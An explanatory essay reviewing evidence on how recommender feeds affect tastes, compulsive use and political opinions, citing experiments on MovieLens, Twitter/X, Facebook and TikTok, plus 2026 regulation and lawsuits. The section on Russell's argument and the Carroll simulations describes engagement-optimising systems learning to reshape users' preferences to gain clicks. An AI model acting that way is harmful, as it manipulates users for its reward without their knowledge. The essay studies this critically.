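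Even if the campaign at first only revealed an interest in games, two months of extra games videos might have strengthened it. The late-night effect roughly halved between the first and eighth weeks after the campaign, so there is no sign that it reinforced itself for the average user. But there could still be a few people whose interest kept growing.

Discovery is therefore the likelier explanation for most of the increase, but the data don't rule out a created taste, and nobody surveyed the users. The platform could have tested this further by giving some users from each group the same selection of videos in July and comparing what they played.

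### Russell's predictability argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a bolder claim in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks does best not by showing people what they like, but by acting to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". People with extreme political views are easier to predict, he writes, so the algorithm gains by making people more extreme. The argument needs five premises:

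1. The system's reward is the total number of clicks over a long period.
2. What it shows a person now affects what that person will want later.
3. Some tastes produce more clicks than others, for example because the people who hold them are more predictable.
4. The system can learn which sequences of posts lead people to those tastes.
5. The extra clicks later outweigh the clicks it loses while the taste is changing.

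Suppose Ravi likes football, gardening and old films. The software can't predict which he will be in the mood for, so he clicks on only 10 of the 100 videos it shows him each week. If it showed him only football, he would click on 4 in the first week, because he often wants something else. But suppose he comes to like football more, and his clicks rise to 8, then 14, then settle at 20 a week.

| Strategy | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Each later week | Total over ten weeks |
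|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve his present mix | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Show only football | 4 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 166 |

A system that counts only this week's clicks serves the mix. A system that counts clicks over three weeks does the same, because the mix gets 30 clicks and the football strategy gets 26. Over four weeks the football strategy wins by 46 to 40, and over ten weeks it is far ahead. If the reward covers enough weeks, the system will find the football strategy by trial and error, without any intention to change Ravi or any concept of a preference.

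The result depends heavily on premise 2. If Ravi never comes to like football, he clicks 4 times a week and the strategy produces 40 clicks instead of 100. Across many users like him, the strategy increases total clicks only if it works on nearly half of them, unless the system can detect early where it is failing and stop using it on those users.

The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* accepts that a sophisticated enough system would do this, but doubts that current ones do. It argues that making people more predictable is difficult, so any gain would be lost in noise and small next to the gain from serving their present tastes better. It also distinguishes changing what people want from giving them information. If YouTube introduces Ravi to a football channel and he then watches every episode, he has become more predictable, but he may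 only have learned that the channel exists.

The first premise isn't true of every system either. X's published formula, for instance, scores each post by the predicted response to that post alone. Carroll, Russell and their colleagues wrote in 2022 that recommenders had traditionally served users' current desires, and that training for long-term engagement was a growing trend. But a company can select for long-term use even when its algorithm doesn't, by running two versions of a feed for three months and keeping the one that people use more. If one version happens to shift tastes in a profitable direction, the company could select it without knowing why people used it more.

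Russell also lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences of such algorithms. The five premises explain why a system might push people towards extreme views, but his claim about fascism would also require evidence that real systems do this on a very large scale.

### Simulated users

The simulation by Carroll and colleagues shows that the argument works when its premises hold. Each simulated user's taste was a direction on a circle, and everyone started near 130 degrees. The researchers made users choose more consistently if their tastes lay near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving their tastes there. They also had users adjust their tastes towards whatever the feed seemed likely to offer, an idea borrowed from an economic theory of chosen preferences.

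The recommender trained for long-run engagement moved users' tastes into one small region of the circle. The one trained only on the immediate response moved them in the same direction, but less strongly. With random recommendations, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. Judged by the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations, the long-run recommender's choices scored −1.09 and the short-run recommender's scored 2.01.

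In the same work, Carroll and colleagues propose a way to look for such shifts before releasing a recommender. They trained a model on simulated histories that contained only what each user had been shown and had chosen. The model estimated users' hidden tastes almost as well as a method given the true rules for how those tastes changed. But it had to assume a rule linking tastes to choices, and nobody can check its estimates for real people against their true tastes.

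This supports premise 4, since the software learned how to shift the simulated users' tastes. It can't support premises 2 and 3, because the researchers built those into the users. It also can't show that premise 5 holds for real people, whose tastes might change more slowly or not at all.

A related simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh has the same limit. Sparr (2022) reports in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* that their simple trial-and-error system learned to polarise users when the simulation included a rule that exposure to opposing views made people more polarised. Sparr also built his own simulations, in which he deliberately rewarded systems for influencing users. He says his thesis isn't meant to prove that such manipulation is happening now, or even that current technology could do it.

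Language models can simulate the users instead, so researchers don't have to write a rule for how tastes change. *SimUSER* (2025) had 50 simulated users scroll through a service that recommended only action and horror films, then rate 500 films picked at random. They tended to rate action and horror films higher, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. This matches the exposure effect in people, who tend to like something more after repeated contact with it. But a language model has learned from text about people, so it may produce ratings that suit a character who has just scrolled through 50 pages of horror. The paper calls for further validation on other data.

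### Experiments on real people

In the experiments that Adomavicius and colleagues reviewed, real people's ratings did move towards the number that the recommender displayed. Cosley and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2003 on MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site. These effects are on how people rate something they have already seen. A viewer who gives a comedy four stars instead of three and a half may have no greater wish to watch another, so the experiments only weakly support premise 2. They do show that a recommender can distort the ratings it later learns from.

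A later MovieLens experiment looked at what people expected to enjoy. *The Value of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan for the study. The researchers took the 750 films with the highest predicted ratings for each user and divided them at random into three sets of similar quality. The site would neither recommend the films in the first set nor ask about them. Users would say how much they expected to like films in the second set and how certain they were. They would answer the same questions about films in the third set, which the site could also show among its eight "top picks", with a predicted rating. Comparing the first two sets shows the effect of bringing a film to someone's notice, and comparing the last two shows what the recommendation adds.

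*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022) found that recommending a film increased viewing more than just drawing people's attention to it did. Recommendations also reduced users' uncertainty about the films they had been least sure of. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the information in a recommendation mattered more than the reminder that a film existed, particularly for less experienced users. On this evidence, recommendations mostly help people discover what they would like.

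However, the experiment was poorly suited to detecting the creation of new tastes. The plan required participants to have rated more than 100 films already, so many of them probably had settled tastes. Someone's expected rating for a western could also rise either because she learned that it was a good one or because she had come to like westerns. The fall in uncertainty suggests that she learned about the film, but doesn't rule out a change in taste. Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues (2024) also report in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* that the people who answered the questions were not a random selection of users, and that the answers covered only a limited part of the site's catalogue.

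Few experiments record people's stated preferences both before and after exposure. Kasangu, Starke and Trattner came close to this in *More of the Same?* (2025), using a news service. On the first day, participants said whether they liked or disliked each of 12 topics and saved at least five articles from a general feed. They answered the topic questions again 48 hours later and received a personalised feed. For a randomly chosen half, 70% of the feed resembled the articles they had saved, compared with 30% for the others. Of the 200 people who started, 166 finished.

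None of the 12 preferences changed significantly. The average shifts ranged from a fall of 0.08 for sport to a rise of 0.02 for entertainment. But the second set of questions came before the personalised feed, and the analysis combined both groups, so the result can't show whether personalisation changes tastes. It shows only that people's interests were fairly stable over two days after one session with a general feed. The study would have been a much better test if it had asked the questions at the end and repeated them a month later. Kasangu and colleagues call for follow-ups over weeks or months.

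*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a large experiment on a social media platform, with a design better suited to the problem. The control group kept its personalised feed. For the treatment group, the software replaced each user's preference profile, the list of numbers it uses to predict what that user will like, with a random profile from the control group. This closely resembles the random recommender that Carroll and colleagues used as a baseline, but with real people. However, the treatment group also saw less popular posts, so a difference in behaviour could come from duller posts as well as from the loss of personalisation. Researchers could use this design to test for created tastes by surveying both groups at the start, giving everyone the same feed at the end, and comparing what the two groups chose.

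## Compulsive use of feeds

People use a feed compulsively when they use it more than they want to and have tried and failed to change that, so a log of hours isn't enough to identify compulsive use. A retired man who watches four hours of snooker videos a day and is happy to continue is a heavy user but not a compulsive one. A nurse who means to stop after twenty minutes, usually stops after an hour, and has deleted and reinstalled the app three times is using it compulsively, though she watches a quarter as much as he does.

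A clinical diagnosis requires more than a gap. Psychiatrists diagnose gambling disorder, for example, when someone struggles to control their gambling and continues despite harmful consequences. The only harm to the nurse may be a little lost sleep.

One could ask people about the gap between how much they use feeds and how much they want to, but many will say they should use their phones less without much intention of doing so. Economists prefer to see whether people will act, or pay, to limit their own use. They treat what a person would choose in advance as what she wants, rather than what she chooses with the app open. This standard is reasonable but not neutral, since people can be too strict with themselves when they plan ahead.

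### Paying people to cut down

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, *American Economic Review*, 2022) defines addiction as the combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something today increases demand for it tomorrow. Self-control problems mean that people use more than they would have chosen the day before. A habit alone need not be bad, as when someone learns to enjoy running.

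In 2020 the three economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads. Each participant installed an Android app that recorded screen time. The researchers counted time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers as social media use. They then randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other.

The first treatment was a bonus that, for three weeks, paid participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their daily use. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39% of the control group's average. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes less per day over the next three weeks and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. This is the evidence for habit formation, because cutting use in one period lowered use in the next.

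Participants predicted this lasting effect quite accurately but didn't act on it. The researchers had told them about the bonus three weeks before it began, and someone who took her own habits into account would have started cutting down immediately to make the paid weeks easier. The early reduction was only 12% of what the economists' model predicts for such a person, and may have been zero.

The second treatment was a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user couldn't override it immediately. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept them through the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three more weeks with the tool, which they would have no reason to do if they always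 stopped using their phones when they meant to.

Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than double the 22 minutes that the limits removed, because the extra use forms habits that increase later use. After the 56-minute cut, use was still 19 minutes lower in the next period and 12 minutes lower in the one after. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, these later reductions would total about 52 minutes, or 92% of the original cut. By this rough calculation, a permanent 22-minute increase in use would grow to about 42 minutes (22 × 1.92). The full model, which makes more detailed assumptions about how people respond to their habits, gives 48.

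The estimate is less certain than the experimental results because it assumes, among other things, that demand is linear and that habits fade at a constant rate. It also assumes that the time limits removed self-control problems entirely. If they removed only some of these problems, the true figure is higher. However, the surveys guided people to set limits that matched their stated ideal, and the economists expect that a tool without this guidance would have had a smaller effect.

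People also vary widely around the 48-minute average. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how long they spent on their phones.

The experiment can't show how much of the 48 minutes the feeds caused. Everybody kept their usual feeds, and the total included web browsers, which people also use for tasks like paying bills. To isolate the recommender system's effect, researchers would have to give some people a chronological feed and see whether their self-control problems shrank. The sample didn't include anyone under 18, and the six apps didn't include TikTok. Allcott and colleagues note that short videos have become much more popular since 2020 and that young people may be more prone to forming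 habits, so the figure for a teenager on TikTok today could be considerably higher.

### Tweets that people engage with and tweets they want

The posts people respond to can also differ from the posts they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues looked for this difference on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

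The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17). The chronological feed also reflected users' choices of whom to follow, so a taste for angry accounts can't explain the whole difference.

Participants did not prefer the political tweets the ranking picked, which suggests that the ranked feed does not show more angry political posts simply because people like them. Yet Twitter's own randomised experiments, which the researchers cite, found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. A company that judged the two feeds by time spent would therefore keep the ranked one.

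The researchers also built a third feed from the tweets each person said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the person's existing views.

This is evidence of a mismatch between engagement and preference, but it doesn't measure compulsive use. The survey didn't record whether anyone had tried to leave Twitter and failed. The mismatch also concerned political tweets, so users may not have disliked the ranked feed overall. The ranked tweets made readers happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. People may also say in a survey that they dislike hostile tweets because that is the respectable answer.

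### Is "addiction" the right word?

The DSM-5, the main American manual of mental disorders, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but has no diagnosis of social media addiction. Researchers in different fields still disagree about how to define social media addiction. The absence of a diagnosis doesn't prove that there is no disorder, because manuals change. For example, the World Health Organization added a disorder for digital gaming in 2018.

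A better reason for caution is that the usual survey questions capture a lot of ordinary behaviour. More than 70% of participants in the 2020 experiment often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up. On the researchers' scale, 41% often or always experienced at least one component of severe addiction and 84% at least one component of moderate addiction, a category too broad to identify people who need treatment.

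The benefits of cutting down were also modest. The bonus group improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an overall index of well-being, mainly because people could concentrate better. Allcott and colleagues put this at 25–40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help and individual therapy. But they found no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. The limits had a smaller effect on the index, which could have been due to chance. These results cover at most six weeks of reduced use, so they don't rule out larger benefits from quitting for a year.

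People can overuse a platform and still benefit from having it. Economists estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year, while individual platforms provide them with benefits worth from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

The case for the word "addiction" is that the experiment found both features economists use to define it, habit formation and poor self-control, in participants' behaviour as well as in what they said. These features also closely match the clinical features of gambling disorder. Participants whose use fell reported losing less sleep to their phones and having less trouble putting them down. This pattern would be surprising if people were simply enjoying themselves.

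The economists' definition is useful for estimating how much people overuse these apps, but it doesn't distinguish an irritating habit from an illness, so "compulsive use" is a safer term than "addiction" for what they measured. Someone who has lost a job or most of her sleep because of scrolling may well be addicted, but her score on a phone-use questionnaire can't establish that.

### The European Commission on TikTok's design

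In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the app's highly personalised recommender system (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). Infinite scroll removes the bottom of the page, where a reader might otherwise stop, and autoplay starts the next video without a tap.

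The Commission argues that constantly rewarding users with new videos puts them into "autopilot mode" and that TikTok didn't adequately assess the risk of compulsive behaviour. It says the company disregarded warning signs such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Both are sensible to monitor, but they measure heavy use better than compulsive use. The retired snooker fan, for example, would score highly on both. Allcott and colleagues suggest a more precise distinction, in which a feature is addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it and merely engaging if they would choose to keep it. TikTok could apply this by asking a random group of users each Sunday whether they want autoplay for the coming week.

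The Commission's complaint that people can easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools, and that parental controls take time and skill to set up, has firmer experimental support. In the 2020 experiment, the limits that worked were mostly ones that users couldn't immediately override. The researchers also varied the override rule across participants, from an instant override, through delays of two, five or twenty minutes, to no override at all. They are using these differences to study how much friction helps before people abandon the tool.

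The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and change its recommender system. When a Chinese platform put bedtime reminders into people's feeds, late-night use went up, so an effective break would probably have to stop the feed rather than add another video to it.

The Commission drew on TikTok's internal data and risk assessments, published research, and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission: TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*. News coverage up to mid-November 2026 reported no final decision. The Commission has also proposed a broader law, the KIDS Act. Martin reports that it would prohibit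 platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend posts to children.

### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, whom the court called KGM and her lawyers called Kaley. She said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) puts the award at $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages.

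Kaley's lawyers concentrated on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, shields platforms from responsibility for what other people post. During the five-week trial, the companies repeatedly objected that questions were straying into content. Design and content are hard to separate in practice, since infinite scroll would probably not have kept her scrolling if the posts had bored her. Batt and Dinçer (2025) report in *August & September 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* that a California state court had admitted expert testimony on social media addiction in this litigation in 2025. That ruling allows a jury to weigh the testimony but doesn't make social media addiction a recognised diagnosis.

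Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". That may be true, but it doesn't contradict the verdict, because a substantial factor can be one of several causes and the jury found two companies responsible.

The verdict also doesn't show what these apps do to teenagers on average. Suppose an app made 2 teenagers in 100 seriously ill, made 40 slightly happier and had no effect on the other 58. A jury could correctly find that it had harmed one of the two, even if the average effect was close to zero. Kaley's case was also one of thousands brought by people who believed they had been harmed, and those people are not a random sample of users. Likewise, the small average benefits that adults got from a few weeks of lighter use are not evidence that the apps didn't harm Kaley.

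One day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury sided with state prosecutors, found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal. The finding is about children in general, so it is broader than the one in Kaley's case, but the penalty is a punishment and doesn't measure how many children suffered or how badly. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge imposed a much larger penalty of $25 billion on Meta after a verdict on other matters. According to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026), that jury found that the company had misled Facebook users about data privacy and its handling of hate speech.

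The Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in early June to set aside the verdict in Kaley's case or order a new trial. Meta filed its notice of appeal in July, and Google said that YouTube would appeal too.

No second Los Angeles jury has yet reached a verdict on the same question. Two more teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive habits that began when they were children. Both settled with TikTok, YouTube and Meta by the end of October. Novak Jones (2026) reports in *Snap settles with two teens during trial* that Snap, the last defendant, settled after jury selection had started. The first school district due for trial also settled with all the companies. In August, Meta had agreed to pay nearly every state and US territory up to $18 billion in total and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. $5 billion of that depends on the states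 reaching similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect the next test trials to begin in March 2027.

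## How a ranked feed changes political opinions

Ranked feeds may change people's political opinions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that people felt worse about their political opponents right after reading the tweets that Twitter's ranking had picked, but the survey couldn't show whether the feeling lasted.

A feed could change three kinds of political attitude. An issue opinion is a view on a policy or event, such as whether to send weapons to Ukraine. Party identity is a person's sense of being a Democrat or a Republican. Hostility to the other party, which political scientists call affective polarisation, is dislike of its supporters. Researchers often measure it by asking people how warmly they feel towards those supporters on a scale from 0 to 100.

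People's political priorities, their party loyalty and their feelings about the other party can change separately. A Republican who reads about border crossings every day for a month may decide that immigration is the country's most urgent problem, but feel no more Republican and no colder towards her Democratic neighbours. A study that measured only her feelings towards those neighbours would miss the feed's effect on her priorities.

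### The experiment on X

In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and randomly assigned each of them to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had used before. Participants earned a few dollars for staying on that feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who completed the final survey, 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

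This was really two experiments. For the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, it measured the effect of switching the algorithm on. For the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed, it measured the effect of switching it off. The results for each group were:

| Final result | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
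| Calls the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative about Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky.

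These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the Trump question runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points, so the true effect could be tiny or twice as large as the estimate. A study that asks many questions will also find some differences by chance. To guard against this, the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. The index moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21), which is fairly strong evidence of a small shift.

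Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on any of these opinions. Neither switching it on nor switching it off had a measurable effect on a combined score for party identity and hostility to the other party, and the estimated change for people who switched it on was −0.004 standard deviations. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may change faster than political identities, which might take much longer than a few weeks to change.

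The shift seems to have happened mostly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed, but the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably. If the pattern is real, the algorithm mainly changed the views of people who were already open to conservative arguments.

The content of the feeds helps explain the direction of the shift. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were about 3% more common. The algorithmic feed also had 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists.

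X's algorithm could move users towards conservative positions without X intending to favour conservatives. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promoted highly engaging political posts, which happened to be more conservative. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, which fits his account. But comparing the two feeds can't show why X's software ranked posts as it did.

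### The accounts people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues think that switching the algorithm off had no effect because people keep following accounts it has shown them. Suppose Ravi, who has always used the chronological feed, tries the algorithmic one. It shows him a post he likes by a conservative activist he has never heard of, and he follows her. If he goes back to the chronological feed a month later, he will still see her posts, because that feed shows every account he follows.

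The researchers checked this with 2,387 participants who let them see which accounts they followed. Among those who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised the share who followed any conservative account from 8.0% to 11.7%. It had no significant effect on following liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching the algorithm off didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

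The new follows also changed what people would see without the algorithm. The browser extension recorded both feeds again at the end of the study. The chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Relatively few participants ran the extension, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

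New follows probably don't explain the whole change in opinion. The share of people following any conservative account rose by less than the share with a negative view of Zelensky. Some people who already followed conservative accounts may have followed more, which this figure wouldn't count. Others may have changed their minds because of posts the algorithm showed them from accounts they never followed. If so, their new opinions might last simply because people rarely reconsider their view of a foreign president.

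### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Before the X experiment, the best evidence suggested that ranking had little effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election campaign, academics working with Meta moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. They reported the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). The change substantially reduced the time people spent on the platforms (Scimex). Users saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook (Princeton SPIA, 2023). But the study found no significant change in users' issue polarisation, hostility to the other party or political knowledge.

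Two companion experiments on Facebook also found no detectable effect on polarisation. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues lowered the ranking of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics, for 23,377 participants over three months. Posts from like-minded sources fell from about 54% of what people saw to 36%, but none of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. The other experiment removed reshared posts from people's feeds. This cut the political news they saw by more than half and left them knowing less about the news, but had no significant effect on polarisation.

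These were large studies. Guess and colleagues had enough participants to detect a change in hostility of about 0.03 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of their measures. The shift in opinion on X was also 0.12 standard deviations, so they could have missed an effect slightly smaller than that.

The Meta experiments were also better suited to finding polarisation, the distance between the two sides, than a shift in one direction. If a feed moved every user slightly to the right, Republicans would move further from the centre and Democrats closer to it, and the distance between them might stay the same. The X experiment found a conservative shift without an increase in hostility, a pattern that a study of polarisation could easily miss.

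Even on polarisation, a small effect in such an experiment could be consistent with a large national effect. According to a post on the blog tecunningham (2023), the researchers changed one person's feed but not those of her friends and family, and surveyed people after an average of about six weeks. Facebook had also sharply reduced partisan content before the experiments began. By the post's rough estimate, social media's total effect on polarisation would be 10 or 20 times what the experiments measured. An individual effect of 0.03 standard deviations would then mean a national effect of 0.3 to 0.6, compared with a rise of about 1.1 standard deviations in hostility between the parties over 40 years.

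The multiplier is only a guess, and the same post gives good reasons to doubt that social media was the main cause. Hostility had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to be online. Still, an experiment on individual feeds can't measure every effect of ranking. If angry posts get more readers, for example, politicians and activists may write angrier posts, which also reach people with chronological feeds.

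### Does switching a feed off undo its influence?

Gauthier and colleagues argue that their results help explain why the Meta experiments found no effect on political opinions. If a feed has already changed people's opinions and the change lasts, switching off the feed will not reverse it.

A study that switches some users from a ranked feed to a chronological one may find no effect on opinions even if the ranked feed had already changed them. For example, years of using a ranked feed might move a group from 50 to 53 on an opinion scale from 0 to 100. A researcher then switches half of the group to a chronological feed for seven weeks. If the earlier change lasts, both halves score 53 at the end, whereas both would score 50 if the feed had never influenced anyone. The difference between the halves is zero either way, and the researcher can't tell the two cases apart because everyone had used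 the ranked feed before the study.

If switching off a ranked feed has no measurable effect on people's opinions, the feed may have had no influence or a lasting one. The result can rule out an influence that fades quickly. Suppose the feed had moved people's average score from 50 to 53, and that this change halved every two weeks without the feed. After seven weeks, the people who switched would be back to about 50.3, and a large study would detect the 2.7-point gap between them and the people who kept the feed.

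To conclude that Facebook and Instagram had a lasting influence that the 2020 experiments missed, one needs four premises:

1. Switching on a ranked feed changes opinions.
2. The change lasts after the person stops using the feed.
3. People who were already using the ranked feed had gone through the same change earlier.
4. What happened on X in 2023 also happened on Facebook and Instagram before the autumn of 2020.

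The X experiment directly supports the claim that switching on a ranked feed can change opinions, because the researchers randomly assigned who switched. But it is only one experiment, and its effects were modest. The researchers also didn't predict that switching the feed on and switching it off would have such different results. Philine Widmer, one of the four, told PsyPost (2026) that they had expected some effect but "did not expect the effects to be so clearly one-directional". Their explanation for the difference therefore came after the results, and it still needs to be tested in a new experiment.

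The difference between the effects of switching the ranked feed on and switching it off is unlikely to be due to chance. If switching it off had undone the effect of switching it on, opinions should have moved back by about 0.12 standard deviations, or at the very least by 0.04. Instead, they moved an estimated 0.017 in the conservative direction, and a rough interval calculated from the published figures allows for a move back of no more than about 0.03. A small sample can't explain the null result, because three times as many people took part in the switching-off half of the study as in the other half.

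Nobody has tested directly whether the change lasts. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), a press release about the study, says that the effects persist "even after users return to a chronological feed", but the researchers didn't switch any participants to the algorithm and then back again. The evidence that the change would last is indirect. People followed new accounts, which would have stayed in their chronological feeds. Researchers could test this by giving people the algorithm for seven weeks, taking it away for another seven, and comparing them with people who never had it. They could also ask some of the first group to unfollow the accounts they had added, to see whether those accounts were sustaining the new opinions.

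The table gives some support to the idea that long-term users had already changed. After seven weeks, 40.9% of people who had switched the algorithm on viewed Zelensky negatively, compared with 41.0% of those who had used it all along and 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The priorities show a similar pattern. This is what one would expect if the algorithm had changed long-term users' views earlier and new users were catching up.

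But the two groups chose their original feeds, so they may have differed for other reasons. People who began on the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a college degree and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics and still found that only switching the algorithm on had an effect. They couldn't reweight for traits they hadn't measured. For example, people who turn off the algorithm because they like to control what they read may react differently to its recommendations than people who never thought about the setting.

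The users who chose the chronological feed are also hard to explain if exposure to the algorithm has lasting effects. The algorithmic feed was X's default, so many of them had probably used it before they turned it off, and it is unclear why it hadn't already changed their opinions. They may have left it too quickly, or the algorithm may have started to promote different accounts since then. In either case, a person's first exposure to the algorithm wouldn't permanently determine how it affects their opinions.

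The argument is weakest where it extends the findings from X to Facebook and Instagram. About half of the posts in the X feeds were political. On Facebook in 2020, only 6.9% of what the median user saw was about politics, though the two studies defined political content differently. A ranked feed on Facebook therefore had far less political material that could change anyone's mind. Switching on Facebook's algorithm for people who have never used it would settle the question, but nobody has run that experiment, and such people would be hard to find.

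Gauthier and colleagues also cite experiments in which people stopped using Facebook. Leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm, so it should reveal effects that a change of feed would miss. A 2018 experiment found that people who left Facebook became less polarised. But the blog post on the Meta experiments shows that this result relied heavily on a question about which side's news people had recently seen. Without that question, the effect halved and was no longer statistically significant. The experiment also found no significant change in either of its measures of hostility. It is therefore weak evidence that Facebook had been changing people's attitudes.

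### Changing the posts instead of the feed

A switch from one feed to another changes thousands of posts at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one type of post in the feed. *Science* published the study in 2025.

Participants installed a browser extension that sent their X feed to a language model whenever they opened the feed. The model was used to identify posts that express hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic behaviour. It scored every political post on eight features, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. Such posts made up about 11% of the average participant's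 feed.

The study ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. It did not alter their feeds for the first three days, then altered them for the next seven. One experiment pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so that people saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. The other added about 11 hostile posts a day, which raised exposure by 23%.

People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-point scale (interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder (interval 0.17 to 4.79). The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. Most participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

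Piccardi and colleagues compare these two-degree changes to about three years' growth in hostility between American parties, but nobody knows how long the changes lasted, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended. The effects on anger and sadness that participants reported while scrolling no longer appeared in that survey. The researchers also recruited only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political or social content, a few months before a presidential election. The effect is probably smaller for someone who uses X to read about football.

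The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues shows that a feed can change hostility within a week, whereas the 2023 experiment on X found no such change in seven weeks. The two results are compatible because the X experiment was not designed to change the number of hostile posts as sharply. People who moved to the algorithmic feed saw more posts from activists on their own side, but also much more entertainment.

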